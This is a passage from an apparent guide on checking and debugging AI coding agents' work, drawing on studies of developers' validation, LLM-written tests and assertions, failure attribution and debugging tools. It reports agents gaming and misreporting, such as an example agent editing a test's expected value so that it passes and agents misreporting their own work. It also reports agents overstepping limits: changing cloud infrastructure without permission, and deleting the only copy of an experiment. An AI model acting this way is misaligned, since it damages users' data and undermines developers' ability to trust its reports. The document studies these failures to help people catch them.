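Multiplying the four shares gives the proportion that got all the way through:

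0.563 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.867 ≈ 0.366

That is 26 of 71. Participants resolved two more defects outside this path, by inspecting the code or through a more general check.

Deciding what to check was clearly the main difficulty, since by far the largest loss was at this first stage. If every participant had made a relevant check and the later shares had stayed the same, they would have resolved about 65% of the defects, compared with only 56% if the three later stages had been perfect and the first had not changed. The 65% figure is probably too high, because people who don't think of a relevant check may also be worse at interpreting one.

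Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of those, however, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. Perhaps the most surprising failures were the five in which the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

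How hard a defect was to catch depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Planted error | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Treats upper and lower case as different when sorting | The same tag in both cases | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
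| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable conflicts | Uses `<=` instead of `<`, so back-to-back classes merge | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

The billing error was the easiest of the six. The hardest was the same mistake as in the sales report, a `<=` where the code needs `<`, and only one participant in twelve resolved it. Because the defects varied so much in difficulty, the overall figure of 39% depends on which ones the researchers planted and isn't a general rate at which developers catch errors.

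### Confidence, time and proficiency

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Confidence averaged 4.08 on the timetable task, which nearly everyone got wrong.

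Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a bug may itself make people feel they were thorough.

The two groups differed more clearly in time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the resolved tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after participants found it, so the figures don't show that another five minutes of checking would have led them to resolve the remaining defects.

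Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks and said that failing one made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants' checks became better targeted and that participants interpreted them better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. When participants had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The share of tasks with a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, but after adjusting for the task, this increase could easily be due to chance. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group went without the feedback.

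A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Knowing Python helped. The rates by participants' own description of their proficiency were:

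| Python proficiency | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Each participant had only two silent defects to find, so one more success would move the beginners' rate by about eight percentage points. The correlation is moderate (0.34) and barely statistically significant. Experience with agent tools was not associated with success, and participants who often gave agents long tasks were no better at noticing when the agent had got one wrong.

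The experiment used short functions, planted errors and a scripted agent, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. Developers might check more carefully at work, but they would also have far more code to check, and they would not get the feedback participants received after three tasks about which ones they had got wrong.

### Judging a check by reading it

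Agents increasingly write the checks as well as the code, so developers must judge whether the checks are any good. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. The study used postconditions, which are assertions about what must be true of a function's result.

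The 86 participants were Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The researchers paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by a language model. Each participant judged ten pairs of a function and an assertion, deciding whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour. They were told to assume that the function was right.

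Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases.

Put the other way round, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which makes acceptance weak evidence that an assertion is right. In this experiment, half the assertions were correct. Among those that participants accepted, the proportion was

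0.739 ÷ (0.739 + 0.510) ≈ 59%

A better model would produce a higher share of correct assertions, but the review would still add little. If 90% were correct before review, the same acceptance rates would raise that share to about 93%.

The function with the largest gap returns the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once and in order. The incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
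                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result, and `l1` and `l2` are the two lists. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it rejects a correct answer. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function.

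The function's documentation includes two worked examples. The faulty assertion passes on both because neither has a repeated number in its first list, so a programmer would have needed to try a list with a repeated number to expose the error.

Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. They used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought the assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Testing only what already looks suspicious is an understandable way to save effort, but it leaves plausible errors untested. In 12 of the 50 judgments they relied at least partly on intuition, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

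Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. Participants who read explanations that left out part of what the assertion required were less accurate than those who read exact ones, and more confident than those who read none.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or Python expertise improved accuracy, which seems to conflict with the results of Dissanayake and colleagues. But the tasks differed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run and repair the code, and skill may matter more when people can do that. The correlation in that smaller study might also be partly due to chance.

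The assertions came from much older models. The experiment was originally about the explanations, and the researchers noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began their analysis. The gap is large enough that I would be surprised if it disappeared in a replication, but nobody has yet measured it for a full test suite from a current agent.

### Taking the expected result from the requirements

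A check needs an input that makes right and wrong code behave differently, and an expected result that doesn't come from the code. The cancelled charge doesn't meet the first requirement, and the edited 4 doesn't meet the second.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests by running them on a faulty version of a program and on a correct one. The billing task can illustrate their four classes:

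| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Charge of 50, refund of 50, expects 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Charge of 50, refund of 50, expects 50 |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | Charge of 50, cancelled charge of 30, expects 50 |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | Charge of 50, refund of 50, expects 100 |

A test that enforces faulty behavior does more harm than no test, because it fails when somebody fixes the code. The developer then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

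Charoosaei and colleagues planted small faults in 145 real changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of its tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the tests that enforced a fault still did so at the end of the project history that the researchers followed.

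The share of revealing tests was low partly because the model had to keep revising each test until it passed on the faulty code. But ordinary test generators also require tests to pass on the existing code, so they would have discarded the revealing tests. A developer who asks an agent to "write tests for this function" risks a similar result, because the agent may take the expected values from the function's current behavior.

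The remedy is to work out the expected result from the requirement before looking at the output. Models can help. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models wrote expected results from a plain-language requirement, without access to the code. These expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour. The study covers only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement from the known fix, so it already stated the relevant rule.

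### Breaking the code to test the tests

Developers can check whether a test would detect an error by introducing that error on purpose. They change one line, run the tests, see whether any fail, and restore the line. Doing this systematically is called mutation testing, and each broken version is called a mutant.

The sales report shows why this is worth a minute. Suppose the agent has written the correct condition, with `<` and 24 hours, and the test again expects 3 orders. Changing `<` to `<=` raises the count to 4, so the test fails. Changing 24 back to 23 restores the bug that the developer asked the agent to fix, but the test still passes because none of the four sample orders falls in the last hour and the count stays at 3. To catch this bug, the test needs another order in that hour, for example at 23:30.

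Writing the test before the fix would have exposed the same gap. Willison's *Red/green TDD* recommends having agents write tests first, confirm that they fail, and only then write the code. This works particularly well for a bug, because the test can be run against existing code that is already broken. An initial failure shows less when the function is new. The billing test with the cancelled charge fails while the function doesn't exist and passes once the agent has written the faulty version, but the test never involves a refund.

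A mutant can also show that a test's assertions are too weak. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes email. It chose a case in which the messages had already been seen, so the function should return 0 and leave the mailbox unchanged. Its assertions still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`. The reference tests failed on this mutant because they used cases in which the function should mark, delete or move messages.

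Mutation testing tools usually report whether any test ran the broken line and whether any test failed. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), which describes a system for updating tests, treats a mutant on a line that no test runs as a sign of missing coverage, and a mutant that survives on a line that tests do run as a sign of weak assertions. This is a useful first interpretation, but it doesn't fit the sales report. The report's test runs the line and checks the exact count, but it doesn't include an order in the right hour. Some mutants also survive because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour, so a developer shouldn't expect to catch every one.

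### How strong agents' own tests are

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to measure how well agents write tests from a specification alone. It contains 165 command-line programs and an average of 74 mutants of each, with each mutant breaking a single requirement. A test counts as valid if it passes on the original program.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught |
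|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

The two columns correspond closely to Mayo's two conditions. The better models wrote tests that a correct program passes, but about half or more of the faulty programs also passed them.

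Many of the missed mutants could be exposed only by an input that the agent hadn't tried. One program searches code for a pattern and should accept several files, but the mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol used one file and missed it. In another case, Opus chose the right input but checked too little of the output. It asked for a script for the Elvish command shell and tested only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands. The mutant passed even though it produced a script for a different shell, Zsh.

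Egashira and colleagues made their mutants narrow on purpose, and most fail only one test in the full reference suite, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary bugs that agents' tests would catch. Agents did better in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), where their tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 faults planted in code they had changed. The benchmark's held-out tests caught 77.1%.

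People's tests have gaps too. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compares individual tests by four methods and finds Claude's comparable to people's. This is consistent with the other results, because tests can be as good as a person's and still miss a lot. In the changes that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, the projects' existing tests caught 58.6% of the planted faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. These figures are lower than they would be for the libraries as a whole, because the researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover.

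### Comparing with a known result and running the program

Sometimes the expected result already exists in an old invoice, a hand calculation or the output of another program that does the same job. It is good evidence as long as it doesn't share an error with the agent's code.

A developer who knows the correct result still has to decide which inputs to try. Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to consult while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The model could look up the correct output for any input, but its tests still didn't include the inputs that would have exposed most of the mutants.

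Running the program has the same limitation. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison advises developers never to assume that a model's code works until it has been run. Starting the billing program and seeing a total appear would rule out a crash. To check how the program handles refunds, the developer has to enter one and know what the total should be.

For the sales report, the developer can use the old program's output as the known result, even though that program has a bug. The old program leaves out orders from 23:00 onward, so on a day with no orders in that last hour, the old and new reports should be identical. If the developer runs both versions on such a day and includes an order stamped at the following midnight, the agent's faulty version will list one more order than the old one.

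## Finding and correcting the step that went wrong

A check that exposes an error does not show which step caused it. If a developer fixes only the place where the error appeared, the cause may remain, and the agent may keep building on it.

### Why the failure appears late

The step to look for is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. An expert can test a candidate by replacing it with a correct step, leaving everything before it unchanged, and letting the run continue. In the invented run, the first visible failure is the failed test in step 3, but the decisive error is the `<=` in step 2. The agent could also have saved the run at step 4 by going back to fix the condition instead of changing the test, but step 4 is not the decisive error because it came after step 2.

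The distance between a mistake and its first visible sign is often much greater. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git reported that the directory was "not a git repository". A developer who started from that message might create a repository there, which would remove the message but leave the site in the wrong place.

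Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one against the full trajectory. The median run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. In runs where the error produced a visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The most common cause (30.7%) was acting on an unverified assumption, as in the website run. In another 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement.

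A misread requirement can stay hidden even longer. Suppose the shop wants refunds subtracted from the week the customer placed the order, but the agent subtracts them from the week the shop paid them. The agent can write functions and tests that all match its misreading, so every test passes. The error appears only when someone compares a weekly total with the accounts.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAJDEBUG* that the decisive error often came in the middle of a run or later, because the agents spent many steps gathering information before they committed to anything. Reading from the beginning therefore isn't always the quickest way to find it. A developer also can't stop at the first mistake, because it may not be the decisive one. In a sample of 50 failed runs on general tasks, the researchers counted 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. The agents later repaired 205 of the 331 errors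 that weren't decisive, and another 22 did no harm. In one of the harmless cases, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but no later step depended on the number.

### How much there is to search

Hutter and Pradel cite an earlier study in which the average run used between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. Newer studies mostly count steps. The 102 failed coding runs that Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected for *TrajAudit* averaged 51.7 steps of about 5,568 characters each, or about 288,000 characters per run, roughly the length of a short novel. The coding runs that Qi and colleagues annotated from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark averaged 119.7 steps. Token and character counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent program resends the history with each prompt, so a token total may count the same text many times.

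Tool output, such as file listings and source code, made up about three-quarters of the text in the runs from Wang and colleagues. Their diagnostic tool hides most of it and keeps only code changes and outputs with words such as "error" or "traceback", though it can reopen the rest. Developers can filter a log the same way, but a search for error messages would have missed the failed command in the website run because it printed nothing.

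### Bisection over saved states

If the agent program saves the repository after every tool call, a developer can look for the step that broke the code without reading the log. The method is called bisection, and Git has a command for it. Suppose a run has 64 saved states. The code from before the run passes a check, and state 64 fails it. The developer tests state 32. If it fails, the code broke somewhere in states 1 to 32, and if it passes, the break came later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so the search takes log₂ 64 = 6 tests. If state 23 is the first bad one, it goes like this:

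| Test | State | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Fails | 1–32 |
| 2 | 16 | Passes | 17–32 |
| 3 | 24 | Fails | 17–24 |
| 4 | 20 | Passes | 21–24 |
| 5 | 22 | Passes | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | Fails | 23 |

The developer has to use the same check throughout and keep it outside the agent's working copy. The tests saved with each state can't serve as that check. In the invented run, they pass before step 2, fail after it and pass again after step 4, although the faulty condition stays the same from step 2 onward.

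Bisection also assumes that a failure, once present, persists. Suppose the code fails in states 10 to 20, the agent repairs it, and it breaks again at state 41. If the developer tests state 32 and it passes, they discard everything before it. They then find the break at state 41 but miss the earlier one, which might explain both failures.

An unreliable test causes similar trouble. In the table, the test has to fail on states 32, 24 and 23 for the search to end at the right state. If the test catches the fault only 80% of the time, the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. Running the test three times on each state the search checks, and counting the state as failing if any run fails, raises the chance to about 98%. The search then takes up to 18 test runs, which is fewer than testing every state once. Some states may not run because the agent was halfway through an edit, and the developer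 then has to try a neighbouring one.

A mistake in the plan is harder to find by bisection, because it may not change any code. Suppose the agent decides at step 5 that a midnight order belongs to both days but doesn't write the condition until step 30. Bisection leads to step 30, and the developer has to read backward from there to find the decision. Correcting the line written at step 30 repairs the report, but an agent that still has the wrong rule in its plan may apply it again in the next function. This problem is likely to be common, since 42 of the 102 decisive errors in the runs from Wang and colleagues came while the agent was still locating the code to change.

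Bisection finds the step that broke something, so it needs an earlier state in which that thing worked. It can't find the error in the website run because the finished site was never in the repository, so no saved state would pass the check.

### Pausing a run and changing it

AgentStepper, a debugger by Hutter and Pradel, lets a developer step through an agent's run like ordinary code. It can pause the run at a breakpoint before or after any model or tool call. The developer can advance one event at a time, or edit the prompt, the model's answer, the tool's arguments or the tool's output before continuing. In the invented run, a developer could pause before step 4, read the test file and replace the agent's edit with a correction to the condition.

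After each tool call, AgentStepper saves any file changes as a commit, which the developer can open as a diff beside the conversation. The developer can also use these commits as the saved states for bisection. A language model writes the commit messages and a one-sentence summary of each event, so the developer has to check both against the diff.

Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates took part in a test of AgentStepper. Half used it, and the other half read the raw logs in an ordinary editor. They answered 14 questions about one run, then looked for a bug in each of two other runs.

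| Task | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the questions | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs identified | 17% (2 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |

AgentStepper hardly improved comprehension. The difference in bug finding was large, but the groups were very small, partly because the researchers excluded one participant who already knew the agents. Three of the five participants with the debugger found each bug, compared with one of the six without it. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant for both bugs, which is hard to accept because Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.24. Participants also found the work much less frustrating with the debugger, rating their frustration at 2.4 out of 7 instead of 5.4.

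Both bugs were in the agent program, not in code an agent had delivered. In one, a tool reported success without applying the agent's change to the files. The missing diff made this easy to see in AgentStepper, and a developer checking delivered code can also compare the reported success with the diff. But the study didn't test whether the debugger helps anyone find a wrong `<=` in a finished program.

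### Going back to an earlier message

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney et al., 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that send one another messages. It saves the agents' state before each message. A developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. The original conversation remains available for comparison.

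Epperson and colleagues tested it on two web research tasks that their agents consistently failed. One was to find how many at-bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. Six participants looked for the errors and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes per task reading before they edited anything. Eight others received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, but only two succeeded.

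These eight made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Epperson and colleagues suggest that after a late edit, the model may still focus more on the earlier, unedited messages. Two successes can't establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to try the earliest plausible point first. Some edits also failed because the participants didn't know what an agent could do. For example, the web agent handled only one task per instruction, so asking it to visit three sites at once didn't work.

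Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5, mostly because it taught them about the agents' behaviour. In half an hour, most of them made progress in understanding why a run failed, but not in getting it to succeed.

### Letting a model find the step

Researchers have also tried to automate the search, which they call failure attribution. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), models initially located fewer than 15% of the decisive errors. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find all the errors in a run. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 11% for strong models on that harder task.

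Tools have improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first identifies which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects and checks whether a correct alternative at that point would have made the run succeed. In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*, step 16 left the film out of the comparison, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The tool correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

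The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified the exact step that went wrong. RootSE is the set of 102 coding runs that Wang and colleagues assembled.

| Failed runs | One model reading the whole log | Best specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 general tasks | 14.7–17.9% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | 68.3–71.7% | 80.3% |
| RootSE, 102 coding tasks | 24.5% | 52.0% |
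| SWE-Bench Pro, 86 long coding tasks | 7.0–17.4% | 24.4% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro don't carry over to ordinary debugging. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by planting one error in each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. A single planted error is probably easier to find than a natural one among several other mistakes.

The large gap on Who&When is also doubtful. When Deng and colleagues accept answers that are one step off, the score for a single reading rises from 14.7–17.9% to about 46%, while their own tool's best score rises only from 52.7% to 57.1%. Qi and colleagues' figures imply a score of about 35% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 184 runs, against 14.7% in the table. The two groups may have worded their prompts or numbered the steps differently. Being one step off hardly matters to a developer, so the practical advantage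 of specialised tools may be smaller than the gap in exact scores.

The two coding rows are more relevant here. RootSE is a fairly favourable case, because its runs are less than half as long as those from SWE-Bench Pro and each has exactly one failing test, whose error message the tool receives. With the best model tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool named the exact step in 55.9% of runs and came within three steps in 70.6%. Its explanation of the failure was correct in only 45.9%, so the developer should use the answer to decide where to read and work out the cause independently.

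An automated version of bisection did worst on RootSE, finding the right step in only 11.8% of runs. It asks a model which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the question for that half. A log of about 52 steps needs roughly six such judgments. If each were right 70% of the time, all six would be right in about 12% of runs (0.7⁶). Bisection over saved states avoids this problem when it can use a reliable test instead of a model's judgment.

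In another 2026 benchmark, models must find the first mistake in a run, which may not be the decisive one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, and the best one found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs. Newer models may do better on all these tasks. In about 8% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs, the three human annotators each chose a different step.

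Warning a developer during the run is harder still. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether it was already too late for the agent to recover. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. A developer who asks a model to watch or diagnose a run should therefore give it the requirements as well as the log.

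### Four ways to repair the work

Once developers know which step was wrong, they can edit the code by hand, tell the agent to fix it in the same session, return to an earlier state and change the instruction, or start over.

| Repair | What persists | What needs review again |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by hand | All files and the full conversation | The edited lines and anything that depends on them |
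| Instruct the agent in the same session | All files and the full conversation | Every change since the instruction |
| Return to an earlier state | Files and conversation up to that point | Everything after that point |
| Restart from the original code | The request, as revised, and any standing instructions | The whole run |

Editing by hand is best when the fault is small and the developer understands it. Making the two changes that repair the sales report takes less time than writing a prompt. But the conversation still contains the agent's claim that the old count was out of date. If the developer continues the session without correcting that claim, the agent may undo the repair.

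Instructing the agent keeps its useful work, but also everything that led it astray. The new changes may affect code the developer has already approved, which is why the Microsoft interviewees complained about repeated review. The agent may also misdiagnose the problem. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and unsuccessful attempts took 12. These agents were working without human help, but the results suggest that if a correction has had no effect after about a dozen steps, the developer should question the diagnosis before asking for another attempt.

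Returning to an earlier state removes the mistake from the files and the conversation, if the agent program can restore both. The developer has to return to a point before the decisive error, not just before the visible failure. In the website run, returning to step 22 would leave every page in the wrong directory, while returning to step 1 would let the agent find the right one. In a test on 30 of Wang and colleagues' runs, annotators replaced the decisive step with a correct one, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is encouraging, but the annotators had already studied how each run failed, and a developer would first have to find the decisive step.

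A restart discards the correct steps along with the wrong ones. If the decisive error is at step 7, only six good steps are lost, but restarting is much more wasteful when the error comes late in a run of 120 steps. Several Microsoft interviewees preferred restarting to making further corrections. Restarting makes particular sense when the original request was ambiguous, because every later step may rest on the wrong reading. It works better with a diagnosis of what went wrong. Qi and colleagues turned the diagnosis of each failed run into guidance for a new attempt at the same task, and success improved by 10.8% on average.

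None of these repairs reverses what the agent did outside the saved files. AGDebugger can return to the moment before an agent sent an email, but the recipient will still have the email. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the run as solved. Restoring the code or restarting the agent wouldn't bring the experiment back.

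### Whether the correction caused the success

After a hand edit, the developer can check the cause by undoing the edit and seeing whether the test fails again. The other three repairs rerun the agent, and because a model's output varies, the new run might have succeeded without the changed instruction. Participants using AGDebugger were often unsure whether an edit had made any difference.

Suppose that from a saved state, the agent succeeds in 40% of runs with the original instruction. If the developer makes a change to the instruction that has no effect and tries it once, it will still appear to work 40% of the time. Three successes in a row would happen by chance only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), but the developer doesn't normally know the 40% rate in advance. Estimating it requires runs with the original instruction too, and a few runs of each provide only weak evidence. Five successes in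 five runs with the new instruction, against two in five with the old one, give a *p*-value of about 0.17.

A developer who only needs a correct sales report can skip these reruns and check the code with a test that would reveal the error. The reruns are worth the time when the developer plans to add the new instruction to the project's standing instructions, where it will affect every later task.

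## The skills that make validation possible

Checking an agent's work takes several skills, and being good at one doesn't make up for lacking another. A developer who reads code fluently may still approve the `<=` in the sales report's code if they don't know which day a midnight order belongs to. The shop's accountant knows the rule but might let the agent run a command that deletes last year's orders.

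| Skill | An error it catches |
|---|---|
| Knowing the requirements | The report counts a midnight order on two days |
| Reading code | The agent writes a second version of something the project already has |
| Designing tests | The program ignores refunds, and no test includes one |
| Forming and testing hypotheses about faults | A repair treats the wrong cause |
| Knowing what a command does to a live system | A cleanup deletes the only copy of some data |
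| Knowing how agents typically fail | The agent reports success without having run the tests |

### Where an experienced developer had to step in

In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks lists times she had to correct an agent. She had been programming for more than 20 years and had used agents for several months, mostly to change existing code. Even in successful sessions she intervened all the time, and she often discarded the agent's changes. She groups her examples by how far the damage would have spread, but they can also be sorted by the skill she needed.

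When she hadn't described a feature in detail, the agents often misunderstood what she wanted. She thinks catching these mistakes takes attention more than development experience. One agent built a far more elaborate data display component than the project needed at that point, and only someone who knew the project's needs could recognize that as a mistake.

Reading the code revealed faults in programs that worked. An agent created a user-interface component when the project already had one. Another time, it passed a service two inputs, although the service could have obtained the second from the first. Neither change looks wrong in a diff, so the reader has to know or check what the rest of the code contains.

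The agents also wrote too many tests. They often added a new test where one more assertion in an existing test would have been enough, or checked the same thing in several places. A single later change can then make many tests fail at once, so designing tests includes deciding which to leave out.

Two of her examples involve Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. In one, when a build failed, the agent treated the processor setting as the cause and changed it. The real cause was a copied folder of installed packages built for a different processor. Böckeler had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent. In the other, a build ran out of memory and the agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build used so much. That kind of repair can make the error disappear, but a colleague may later have to diagnose the underlying problem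 without knowing what the agent changed.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that changed cloud infrastructure without permission and put users' data at risk. To prevent this, a developer has to recognise what a command will do, and whether it can be undone, before the agent runs it.

Knowing how agents fail helps a developer write the request. One agent, asked to move a website's interface to new technology, tried to convert every component at once. Böckeler would have started by converting one component and connecting it to the server, to find out early whether the approach worked. A developer who expects agents to do too much at once can ask for that first step in the initial prompt.

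Code that didn't run was the least serious problem, because it would probably never be committed. Böckeler's experience mattered most for faults that make code harder to change, which a team might not discover for weeks or months.

### Failures that newer agents still make

Böckeler's account covers one developer and the tools of early 2025. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and looked for places where the developer objected to what the agent had done. A language model identified 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. An episode can involve more than one kind of failure:

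| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the code or the system | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.9% |

The rate of these episodes fell over time, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log, and 91% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the developer.

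These figures include only failures that a developer noticed and complained about, so they can't show which failures are most common. Developers can easily notice when an agent doesn't follow an instruction, because they wrote it. Defects that nobody notices aren't counted, so the 17.8% for incorrect code probably understates the problem, especially for the developers least able to find such errors.

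Benchmarks don't have this bias, and they show similar weaknesses in newer models. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 combinations of model and agent program, including some with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on large software systems. When agents failed to find the right code to change, the leading cause in all 28 combinations was missing context from other parts of the system. Böckeler's duplicate component is a small example of this. In 27 of the 28, misjudging the scope of the task was the largest or joint-largest problem in understanding the requirements.

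*Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents build on their own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51%. Steps rarely failed for lack of time, since only 12% of all failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In many failed sessions, signs of the defect had already appeared, but the agent found a reason to dismiss them or finished anyway. The agent in the invented run dismissed such a sign in step 4, when it decided the expected count was out of date.

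Agents tend to check too little, even when their results are correct. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which covers software with a visual interface, agents left gaps in their checking in 82 of 84 sampled failures and in 36 of 41 sampled successes. A developer therefore can't identify a wrong result just from a gap in checking, and still has to check the particular thing the agent missed.

Maintainability is also still a problem. In the more recent *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler writes that a codebase written by AI first shows signs of trouble when a small adjustment requires changes to more and more files, or when changes break things that used to work. A developer without her experience could at least count how many files each adjustment changes. Tangled code causes problems for agents too, because they may look in the wrong place or miss a duplicate.

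### What people learn when an assistant writes the code

If developers picked up these skills simply by working with AI, using it would produce enough people able to check it. Shen and Tamkin tested a similar idea with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. In asynchronous programming, a program does other work while it waits for something slow.

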